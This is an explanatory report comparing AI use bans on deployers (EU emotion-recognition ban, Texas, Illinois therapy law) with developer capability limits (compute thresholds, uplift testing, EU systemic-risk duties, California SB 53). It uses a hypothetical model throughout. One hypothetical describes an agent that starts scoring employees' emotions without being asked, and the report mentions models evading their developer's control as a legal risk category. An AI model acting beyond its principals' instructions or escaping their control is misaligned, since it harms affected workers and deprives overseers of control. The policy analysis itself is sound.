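# Banning uses of AI by deployers and limiting the capabilities of models by developers

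## The AI supply chain and two places to put a duty

Laws against dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) can bind the people who use a model or the company that made it. A use ban forbids anyone to use AI for a named purpose, whatever the model. Such a law might stop employers from using AI to read their staff's emotions. A capability limit requires the company that made the model to test it for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, however anyone plans to use it. The company must then restrict the model, add safeguards (refusals, filters, account checks, monitoring) or withhold it. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have imposed both kinds of duty and still argue about the balance between them.

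Most AI products now come out of a long chain of companies. If one company built each product and sold it for one job, there would be little argument over whether to restrict developers or deployers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists seven stages at which a lawmaker could step in: chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, firms that deploy applications, the platforms around them, and end users.

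An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. It has no user interface of its own. An AI system is the whole product, made up of one or more models plus the interface, the filters and the connections to data. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. An AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks, typically contains a general-purpose model. It counts as a system under EU law because, as the European Commission explains in its guidance, it usually has some form of interface.

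### One model, two users

Suppose a developer, meaning an organisation that trains a model, makes a general-purpose model called Halden that processes text, images and speech. The developer licenses a copy to a cloud host, which runs Halden on its own machines and rents out access. A software firm rents that access and builds Halden into a meeting assistant that transcribes calls and answers questions about them. The software firm is an integrator because it embeds someone else's model in its own product. The cloud host and the integrator are both intermediaries because they stand between the developer and the end users.

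Two customers open accounts. One is a call-centre company that uploads webcam and headset recordings of its staff and asks which of them seem resentful or close to quitting. The other is a private person on an individual plan who asks a series of laboratory questions whose answers, taken together, would help in making a pathogen. Both are deployers in the plain sense of the word, since each uses an AI system under their own authority. Nobody at the developer, the host or the integrator designed anything for either task. Halden's ability to do both is a latent capability, which is an ability that nobody designed and that may appear only under certain prompts, with certain tools or after further training.

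*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is divided along a chain like this. Developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how customers will use the models. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less skilled than its developer, yet they fit it to the setting where harm occurs. Users know their own plans best but may not know about defects that people further up the chain have already found.

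In the Halden case, the developer controls the training data, the weights and the tests. Its staff may have measured how well Halden handles virology, and they can train it to refuse or decide not to release it, but they have never heard of the call centre. The cloud host can cut off a customer, but suppose its contract forbids it to read what passes through its machines, so it sees little beyond usage volumes and invoices. The integrator writes the standing instructions that Halden receives with every request, decides who may open an account and can keep logs. It could block questions about mood today, but it probably could not judge whether an answer about virology is dangerous. The call centre knows why it records its staff, and only the private person knows what the laboratory questions are for.

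Reed and colleagues use the term "recipients" for the people beyond the users, who feel the effects but had no part in producing them. Here, the recipients are the staff on camera and anyone who might catch the disease.

Reed and colleagues give reasons to expect only limited benefit from making the parties tell each other what they know. Companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, and sometimes they do not realise that they have created a risk. Other risks come from the combination of parts and appear only in use. For example, Halden's ability to detect tone of voice is harmless in a transcription tool until the integrator adds a box in which managers can type any question. Companies at the bottom of the chain therefore know more about the purposes a system serves, while those at the top know more about its abilities, and a lawmaker has to decide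 which kind of knowledge to build a rule on.

### What each rule asks, of whom and when

In the call centre example, a use ban binds the call centre. The EU has such a ban, which prohibits using AI to infer emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The ban depends on the purpose, so the same firm may use Halden to write the minutes of the same meeting without breaking the ban. The duty applies at the moment of use, though a legislator can also forbid companies to sell a product for the banned purpose. To win a case, the authority has to prove that the firm used AI to infer its employees' emotions. It does not have to prove how capable Halden is or, under many drafts, that anyone suffered.

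A capability limit binds Halden's developer and is triggered by a fact about Halden. That fact may be a test result showing that the model gives real help with a pathogen, or a measurable stand-in such as a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The duty begins before release, when Halden has no users. The authority has to prove that the model had the ability, or just that the developer skipped the test or left out the safeguards. It does not have to find a would-be poisoner. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) bases such duties partly on foreseeability. A developer can foresee, without knowing who its customers will be, that a language model might lower the barriers to designing a chemical weapon.

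Each rule works less well when applied to the other case. Making a biological weapon is already a crime in most countries, so a ban on using AI to do it adds little, and the authority may learn of the person's purpose only after they have acted on it. A capability limit aimed at the call centre would require the developer to remove Halden's ability to detect that a speaker is upset, which is also useful to someone writing captions for deaf viewers. People object to the employer's power over its staff in the call centre, which cannot be found by testing the model's weights.

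### Why product law did not settle the matter

European product law starts from what a product is for. The maker of a medical device, for example, states its purpose, which determines the risks that the maker tests for before selling it. The EU AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, uses the same method. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "intended purpose" as the use that the supplier intends for a system, according to its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

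Older AI suited the method well, for reasons that Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. The builder of a credit-scoring system, for example, trains it on past cases to predict their known outcomes, then checks it on cases left out of the training. The test has an obvious target and a limited range of inputs, and a second tester can reproduce the result.

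A general-purpose language model learns mostly by filling in missing words in huge amounts of text. Nobody trains it at that stage to score borrowers or explain virology, but it can attempt either afterwards with a suitable prompt or some fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Testers can still measure broad abilities such as reasoning, usually with sets of questions, but Wang and colleagues think those scores are often only weakly related to performance on a real task.

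The product-law sequence stalls at its first step when applied to Halden, because the developer can truthfully state that Halden is for a great many things. The Act's notion of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" does not solve this problem. It means use that departs from the intended purpose, and little use does so when almost everything is intended.

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before general-purpose chatbots were widely used. Early drafts focused on end uses. According to Teichmann, the final Act keeps the rules on particular applications and adds a separate chapter regulating the companies that supply general-purpose models. The chapter covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the supplier puts them on the market.

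Wang and colleagues think that regulating models is mostly a mistake. They argue that uses such as writing children's stories and screening tenants share no common risk, so a rule on the model can only target technical properties such as size or computation, which are poor proxies for harm. They call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The criticism is persuasive for the call centre, where employment law already supplies a context and a regulator. It is weaker for the pathogen, because the worry is one specific ability that is equally dangerous in a meeting assistant and a homework app, and no sector regulator oversees the user.

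### "Provider" and "deployer" in EU law

The Act's two main roles are easy to mistake because their names do not match everyday speech. Under Article 3, a provider is anyone who develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Halden's developer is therefore the provider of a model, and the integrator is the provider of the meeting assistant. The cloud host does not become Halden's provider merely by running it, although most people would call the host a cloud provider.

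The term "deployer" is more confusing. An engineer would say that the integrator deployed Halden when the meeting assistant went live. Under the Act, the deployer is the call centre, because it uses the system under its own authority. Reed and colleagues find the Act's wording unhelpful. They use "deployer" for the firms in the middle that adapt a model, and call the call centre's role "user". Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, also use "deployers" to mean those who adapt a general model to a specific use. A reader moving between these texts and the Act can easily assign a duty to the wrong company.

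The Act also defines "deployer" more narrowly than ordinary usage does. Article 3 excludes anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity. The consolidated text of July 2026, in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, keeps that exception and separately exempts such private individuals from deployers' obligations. Although a court might be reluctant to call making a pathogen a personal activity, the person with the laboratory questions is probably not a deployer under EU law, so ordinary criminal law has to deal with them.

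A company's role can also change. Hacker and colleagues list three ways a deployer can become a provider: putting its own name on an existing high-risk system, significantly modifying one, or using a general-purpose system for a high-risk activity such as recruitment. "High-risk" is the Act's category for sensitive applications that are lawful under conditions. If the call centre began using the meeting assistant to rank job applicants, it could have a provider's duties.

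### Whose behaviour has to change

Asking who would have to act differently to comply with a law is a better way to tell which kind of rule it contains than reading its title. If the call centre would have to act differently, the law regulates use. If Halden's developer would have to retrain, test or withhold the model, the law regulates the model, even if the word "use" appears in every clause.

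In 2026, the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, applied a similar distinction to state AI bills in *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey on its blog, Truth on the Market. The Center separated the "model layer", obligations on developers about how they design, train or evaluate the core software, from the "use layer", rules on what people and organisations do with AI once it exists. Roughly three-quarters of the bills it examined address downstream uses. The Center wanted to know how much state law would survive if Congress passed a federal framework that overrode the states. It concluded that most state laws would likely survive in some form if the federal law kept to the model layer.

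The survey warns that a law's label can be misleading. Suppose a state passes a law against fraud committed with AI and makes model developers jointly and severally liable for it, so that a victim can recover the entire loss from the developer alone. Although the law looks like a rule about fraudsters, the Center's researchers point out that it works as a rule on models, because developers must change how they build their systems to escape the liability. They add that a state cannot use a label to control how courts treat its law, since judges look at a law's substance when they decide whether it burdens commerce between states.

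The same test is useful for enacted laws. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, sorted the state AI laws of 2025 by whether they place duties on developers (those who build AI systems) or on deployers (those who use them in business). The table compares some of the groupings in its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) with what each law requires.

| Law enacted in 2025 | MultiState's group | Who has to do what |
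|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers | Large developers of the most advanced models must write, publish and implement a safety framework |
| California AB 853 | Developers | From 2027, platforms that host generative AI systems must not knowingly offer ones that fail to put required hidden labels in their output |
| California AB 316 | Developers | Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI loses the defence that it caused the harm autonomously |
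| Nevada AB 325 | Deployers | Public utilities must not let AI make the final decision to cut service in an emergency |
| New Hampshire HB 143 | Deployers | Owners and operators of AI chat services must not knowingly direct messages to children that are meant to encourage self-harm and certain other dangers |

Only California's SB 53 and the Nevada law fit neatly into their groups. AB 853 applies to an intermediary. The New Hampshire law applies to whoever runs the chatbot. That may well be the company that trained the model, which would comply by changing the product.

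Any single percentage deserves some caution because it depends heavily on how the bills are sorted. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025) covers 210 bills with obligations for industry. It files 41.9% under specific uses or contexts, 29.4% under specific technologies and 23.8% under liability and accountability. These shares are not directly comparable with the Center's three-quarters, because a bill about a technology can concern either its design or its use, and the Forum left out bills on government use. MultiState counted 136 laws enacted by late November 2025. Of these, 65 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, sound or video), mostly by penalising the people who make or spread them. Another 19 governed only public bodies' use of AI, and 16 fell mainly on private deployers. Together these make up about 74% of the laws. That is close to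 the Center's figure, but partly by luck, since MultiState counted enacted laws and the Center counted bills.

The number of laws is also a poor guide to their effect. A deepfake law applies to people one at a time, while a duty on a few developers affects every product built on their models. In June 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that state lawmakers had stepped back from broad bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, and were returning with narrower ones. Many of those concern particular settings, such as employment or children's chatbots, but the states were also examining what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. By October, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency,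 safety frameworks and incident reporting.

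## How a ban on a use works

A use ban describes an act, and an authority can punish someone only if their behaviour fits the whole description. Most bans specify who is bound, what conduct is prohibited, its purpose or effect, and the setting, and then list exceptions. Legislators can make each of these elements broad or narrow, or leave one out, in which case the authority doesn't have to prove it.

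Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists the AI practices banned in the EU. The bans can differ in where they apply and whether harm must be shown. The ban on manipulation applies in any setting, but only if the system distorts people's behaviour, or is meant to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban on inferring emotions requires no proof of harm, but it covers only work and education. The current wording of both is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act after the changes of July 2026.

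### The call centre under Article 5

The emotion ban began to apply on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain how it interprets each item in Article 5. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the obvious place for a national authority to start. They count against the call-centre company, which uploads recordings of its staff and asks Halden who seems resentful or close to quitting.

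The ban applies to the company, as the deployer. The managers who type the questions are not deployers themselves as long as they follow company procedures. The company would still be the deployer if it hired a contractor to operate the tool on its behalf.

The banned conduct is "use", which the European Commission reads broadly to include any misuse that amounts to a banned practice, whether or not the supplier could have foreseen it. Under this reading, it does not help the company that the integrator sold the meeting assistant for taking minutes.

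The next element is the purpose, which must be to infer emotions. The Commission counts intentions as well, so inferring that an employee is "close to quitting" is probably banned, just as inferring that they are "resentful" is. Calling an emotion an "attitude" does not avoid the ban. It does not cover observing that someone is smiling, but it does cover concluding from the lack of a smile that an employee is unhappy. Physical states such as pain and tiredness are outside the ban, so a haulage firm may use AI to spot a drowsy driver.

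The European Commission also says that the inference must rest on biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm. The wording of the ban doesn't include this condition, which the Commission takes from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system". Webcam and headset recordings meet the condition, but a written transcript does not. The company would therefore apparently escape the ban if it gave Halden only the text of the same calls and asked the same question, although the manager would end up with much the same list of names. The Court of Justice could still decide that the ban covers text.

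The ban applies in the workplace, which for the Commission includes virtual workspaces, vehicles and job interviews. In one of the Commission's examples, a call centre breaks the ban if it uses webcams and voice recognition to track its staff's anger, but not if it tracks its customers' anger. Both voices are on the same recording, so a manager could ask Halden how angry each speaker sounds in a ten-second clip and break the ban only for the employee.

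The European Commission reads the exceptions for medical and safety reasons narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, but a tool that looks for burnout or depression among staff remains unlawful. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer might measure stress in people who handle dangerous chemicals if it used the results only for safety. Neither exception covers a company that wants to know who is about to resign. The Commission's guidelines also allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results never reach the personnel department or affect the job. The Act does not contain this exception, so an employer who uses it is relying on the Commission's interpretation.

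None of these steps depends on which model the company used. It would commit the same breach with another developer's model or with one it had built itself. An employer could hardly defend itself by saying that its tool was inaccurate, because lawmakers banned this use partly because they doubted that emotion recognition works at all. The ban also binds the employer whether or not the developer's contract prohibits such use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a blog post from early 2026, accordingly describes Article 5 as a ban on practices and not on technology. To prove its case, the authority needs the managers' questions and the recordings they attached.

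The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The percentage determines the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. These are the highest fines in the Act, and the European Commission gives that as one reason for reading the bans narrowly.

### The seller's side of Article 5

Nearly every item in Article 5 bans placing a system on the market and putting it into service, as well as using it. "Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time, whether paid or free. This includes making it available by download, through the cloud, or through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets other software call the system. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to a deployer for its first use, or starting to use one that an organisation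 built for itself. Only the item on live facial recognition by the police bans use alone.

The integrator could therefore break the emotion ban before the call centre uses the system. The case would be simple if the integrator advertised a dashboard of staff moods, but its product is a transcription tool that can also detect tone of voice. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a companion blog post on emotion recognition, considers almost the same example and finds it unclear whether the ban applies. The Act bans putting a system into service "for this specific purpose", which suggests that a secondary function is not enough. However, the European Commission indicates in a footnote that the capability to infer emotions may be enough at the point of sale. Read literally, the footnote would make the ban close to a capability limit and threaten any office assistant that processes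 speech.

The main text of the guidelines is milder. The European Commission confirms that Article 5 applies to general-purpose systems and expects providers not to supply any that are reasonably likely to behave, or be directly used, in a banned way. Providers should build in effective and verifiable safeguards, but only against misuse they can reasonably foresee and only as far as is feasible and proportionate. They should also exclude banned uses in their contracts and tell customers how to use the system properly, including what human oversight it needs. Deployers must not use any system in a banned way or bypass the provider's safeguards.

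How much a provider can do depends on the ban. If a chatbot tends to manipulate people, its provider can find this in tests and change the design. The Commission concedes that a provider of emotion recognition may not know whether its customer is an employer or whether an exception applies. The provider may then have to rely on contract terms and instructions. It should act if someone reports that a customer is reading its staff's emotions, or if it discovers this through its own checks. It may monitor customers for banned uses but should not put all their activity under general surveillance. In the Halden case, the integrator could comply by adding a clause to its terms and responding to complaints, and a call centre that didn't disclose its banned use might continue it for years.

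Article 5 refers to AI systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the guidelines likewise deal with general-purpose systems and not with the models inside them. On that reading, the seller's duty falls on the integrator, which sells the meeting assistant. Halden's developer has that duty only if it also supplies a finished product, such as its own chatbot. According to *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Latvia's central bank, the 2025 guidelines do not cover the bans on AI-made sexual material that the EU added in 2026, which began to apply on 2 December.

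### Private use and criminal law

According to the European Commission, the Act exempts private users only if their activity is both personal and non-professional. A freelance journalist or doctor who uses AI for work is therefore a deployer, as is anyone who regularly earns money from the activity. The exemption does cover a householder who points a facial recognition camera at the front door, and an autistic person who uses an emotion-reading app to understand friends. Whoever sells the camera or the app still has a provider's duties.

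The exemption also covers less appealing conduct. If a man runs recordings of his wife through Halden to find out whether she is unhappy, the emotion ban does not apply, because a home is not usually a workplace. He also has none of a deployer's duties. The Commission considers that he would keep the exemption from the AI Act even if he broke data protection law in the process, but he would be liable under that law.

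The European Commission maintains that criminal activity is never purely personal, even if nobody profits from it. On that view, the private person with the laboratory questions might be a deployer, despite what the definition alone suggests. This has little practical effect, because no item in Article 5 concerns weapons, so an authority would have no ban to enforce against that person.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt observe in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse in general. It leaves fraud, stalking and the making of weapons mostly to national criminal law, which applies whether or not someone used AI. Criminal law can also apply before any harm is done, since many countries punish attempts and some forms of preparation. But this depends on the police learning of the preparation, and criminal law does not require the integrator or the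 developer to look for it.

### Intent in Texas, setting in Illinois

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* makes most of its prohibitions depend on intent. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Some prohibitions require a "sole intent", such as to infringe someone's constitutional rights. On a plain reading, a defendant who had any other genuine aim would not violate them.

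The governor signed the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) on 22 June 2025. In an attached statement, the governor told state agencies to protect their federal funding if federal law ever stopped states from enforcing AI rules. The Act has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the Legislature's codified text.

A Texan call centre could read its employees' emotions without breaking this Act, which does not ban private employers from doing so. The closest prohibition is the one on discrimination. Suppose Halden gave worse mood scores to staff with foreign accents and the company used those scores to decide promotions. The state attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act, would have to prove that the company meant to discriminate, and unequal results alone would not be enough proof.

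The Texas Legislature gave the attorney general modest tools for finding this out. After someone complains through a page on the attorney general's website, the office can require the company to write a "high-level description" of the system's purpose, data and safeguards, and to provide other relevant documents. The page is for consumers, a term that excludes people acting in an employment context, so it is doubtful whether the call centre's staff could use it to complain about their employer. An accused company has 60 days to correct the violation, and the attorney general cannot bring a case if it does so and documents the correction. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a correctable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncorrectable one. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

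Although the Texas Act refers to developers throughout, a defendant is not liable when someone else uses the defendant's system in a forbidden way. Halden's developer would not have to change anything unless it had a forbidden aim of its own. Under the EU's guidelines, by contrast, providers are expected to guard against foreseeable misuse by others.

Illinois based its ban on the setting in which AI is used, in this case therapy. The General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids any person or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, "detect emotions or mental states",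 or produce treatment plans that they have not reviewed and approved.

In Illinois, a start-up that offers lonely people therapy from a chatbot breaks the law even if it sincerely wants to help them. The law's definition of therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance to someone in distress, but only in a "clinical or professional setting". Halden could therefore lawfully produce a comforting paragraph for a user at home, but not the same paragraph for a client of a counselling practice.

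The boundary is less clear for a general-purpose chatbot that people confide in. The Illinois General Assembly defined therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve mental health, but exempted self-help materials that are open to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. The Act does not settle whether a chatbot is self-help material, so its supplier has good reason to avoid the word "therapy" in advertising.

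The Illinois therapy law treats emotion recognition in almost the opposite way to the EU ban. A therapist in Chicago may not let AI detect a client's emotions, while the EU makes an exception for medical reasons. A call centre in the same city could ask Halden about its employees' moods without breaching the Illinois law. Each legislature banned the use of the same ability where it thought people needed protection.

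The Illinois law has been in force since August 2025, and other states have followed. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois as of November. Rhode Island copied the Illinois structure almost word for word in June, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on an app maker's website. But Tennessee only forbids companies to advertise an AI as able to act as a qualified mental health professional, so a company could keep offering the chatbot if it removed the advertisement.

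The table compares one ban from each of the three laws.

| Element | EU: emotion recognition | Texas: discrimination | Illinois: therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Providers and deployers | Anyone who develops or deploys a system | Anyone offering therapy to the public; licensed therapists |
| Conduct | Selling, supplying or using a system | Developing or deploying a system | Offering therapy through AI; handing certain tasks to AI |
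| Purpose or effect | Inferring emotions; no harm needed | Intent to discriminate; unequal results are not enough | Treating or improving mental health; no bad intent needed |
| Setting | Work and education | Any | Therapy |
| Exceptions | Medical and safety reasons | Insurers and banks that follow their own sector's rules | Religious counselling, peer support, self-help materials |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $200,000 for a violation that cannot be corrected | $10,000 per violation |

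### Noticing the act and proving the purpose

All these bans depend on somebody noticing the act. In the EU, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, and the authority can also investigate without a complaint. But the call centre's staff see only a webcam that was already there. The evidence is a list on a manager's screen and perhaps a log at the integrator. A year after the EU bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them. That could mean companies were complying, regulators were still getting organised, or nobody had noticed the breaches.

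An offer to the public is much easier to notice. A company that sells AI therapy has to tell customers about the service, and an inspector in Illinois can open an account and read what the chatbot writes. This is a practical advantage of banning the offer as well as the use, and it applies equally when an integrator advertises emotion recognition to employers.

The authority then has to find the actor. This is easy when the actor is a company with an address and a payroll, but harder when a manager breaks company rules by uploading recordings through a private account. The European Commission treats employees as part of the deployer when they act within the deployer's procedures and under its control, which leaves open who the deployer is when they do not. The person asking about pathogens is harder still to find, because they may have opened an account under a false name.

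The laws differ most in what an authority must prove about purpose. Under the EU emotion ban, it must show what the company had the system do, and the managers' questions would normally be enough. In Texas, it must show what the company intended, which few companies write down. In Illinois, it mainly has to show what service the company offered and whether a licensed professional conducted it.

Even the EU ban depends on motive in its exceptions. Checking which workers sound stressed may be lawful at a chemical plant but unlawful at a call centre, and an employer under investigation has a strong incentive to say that its purpose was safety. The European Commission therefore wants the employer to show an objective need and consider less intrusive methods, and it suggests a written expert opinion in advance as one safeguard. It is easier for an inspector to check whether such documents exist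 and when they were written than to judge what a manager intended.

AI agents may make purpose harder to prove. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes roles are clearly divided among people. Suppose the call centre gives an agent built on Halden the goal of reducing staff turnover, and the agent starts scoring employees' voices for resentment without being asked. The company is still the deployer, because the agent works under its authority, and the EU ban probably still applies, because the system is inferring emotions at work. A law that requires intent would be much harder to apply, because nobody at the company decided to infer employees' emotions.

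Even when every step succeeds, the penalty for a banned use comes after the act, and often after the harm. This delay is acceptable for some harms. If the call centre denies an employee a promotion because Halden thought she sounded bitter, she has been wronged, but the company can reconsider the promotion, pay her and delete the scores. The harm also builds up over many small decisions, so stopping the practice in its second month prevents most of it. The company has assets to lose, and other employers will hear about the fine. The 60-day correction period in Texas makes sense for harms of this kind.

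Therapy is a harder case because bad advice to a suicidal person can do harm that no later penalty can repair. Illinois partly deals with this by making it unlawful even to offer AI therapy, so the state can act before any client is hurt. This works against companies that advertise, but it does little to protect someone who confides in an ordinary chatbot at home.

A ban that can be enforced only after a use is least suited to harms that are sudden, very large and irreversible, particularly if the person responsible has little money or does not expect to survive. The laboratory questions could lead to a harm of this kind. The police could charge the person asking them with preparing a biological weapon before anyone fell ill, but only if someone had read the questions and understood their purpose. Neither the cloud host nor the integrator is well placed to do both.

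## How a limit on a model's capabilities works

A capability limit applies to Halden's developer before the private person with the laboratory questions opens an account. It works in four steps. First, a trigger determines which developers or models the law covers. Second, the developer or an outside tester checks the model for a dangerous ability. Third, someone compares the result with a threshold. Fourth, if the model has crossed the threshold, a consequence follows, which may be a report to the government, extra safeguards, a delay or no release.

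Suppose training Halden took enough computation to meet the trigger. The developer's staff first give it written questions on virology, which are easy to mark but mostly test what Halden knows. They then run an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people. Two groups of novices plan the same harmless laboratory procedure, one using only a search engine and the other using a search engine and Halden. The first group gets 20% of the steps right and the second gets 50%, so Halden has multiplied the success rate by 2.5. This exceeds the developer's threshold of a doubling, so the developer has to act. It might filter Halden's answers, train Halden to refuse virology questions, and make exceptions for biologists whose identity it has checked.

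The burden of proof matters as much as the threshold, because tests rarely show clearly whether a model has reached it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards against weapons misuse because its staff could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold, though they had not established that it had. A law that restricted models only after a test proved the danger would not have required those safeguards, but a law that restricted models until a test ruled it out would have.

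Legislators have written the triggers themselves, but under every law of this kind now in force, the developer largely sets the threshold for how much danger is unacceptable.

### Compute as the trigger

Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but a developer can estimate in advance how much computation the training will take. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

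training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model with 405 billion parameters and the same number of tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it. These are roughly the sizes of two models that Meta released in 2024. Both are below the threshold of 10^26 in the American state laws, which the larger model would reach only if it were trained on about 41 trillion tokens.

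The formula is approximate. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts. The formula also leaves out later training that adjusts a model based on its successful attempts at tasks, although the EU and the states include that computation in the total.

The two thresholds have different legal effects. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In California, New York and Illinois, 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a "frontier model", so the laws don't cover a model trained with less computation, however dangerous it is. Their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

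In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for these definitions. The Biden administration first used the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had passed it. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The threshold was meant for a handful of models, but the research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

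A compute threshold can also miss capable models. As training methods become more efficient, developers need less computation to reach the same ability. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose Halden's developer distils it into a model with 8 billion parameters, using 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations, far below both thresholds, although the small model may be able to do much of what Halden can. New York's original law covered distilled models, but the state removed that provision in March 2026, as Maldonado notes.

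These are good reasons not to treat compute as a measure of danger, but they matter less if compute only determines who has to run the tests. The developer of a harmless model above the compute threshold loses some time and money. It is worse to miss a dangerous model, which may go untested if it is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would make this less likely but lead to more unnecessary tests.

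Legislators also want a definition that developers can apply in advance. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. A definition based on test results makes it hard for developers to tell before training whether they will be covered. Maldonado nevertheless wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

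### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model that meets the systemic-risk trigger must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is less than half the maximum for a banned use.

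The Act does not list abilities that a model must not have, and developers don't need a licence before releasing a model. However, if the Commission evaluates a model and has serious concerns, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a developer that refuses. These measures apply only if the Commission decides to use them.

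The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns the Act's general duties into a procedure. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused that summer, but developers that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

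A developer that signs must define levels for each of these risks and state which levels it would accept. It tests the model, usually with independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model. This comes close to a ban on releasing dangerous models, but the developer sets the criteria. Halden's developer chose a doubling of novices' success as its limit. A more permissive company could choose a fivefold increase and release the same model without new safeguards, unless the Commission objected.

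### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed the first American law on frontier models, Senate Bill (SB) 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the law as a milder successor to a bill that the governor had vetoed.

SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model has to do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI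 laws as *California SB 53* (2025).

SB 53 requires Halden's developer to publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risks it finds, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to release a model. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The law does not set the thresholds or require a developer to withhold a model that crosses one. If the company honestly reported that Halden had more than doubled novices' success and that it was releasing the model anyway, it could be complying with the law.

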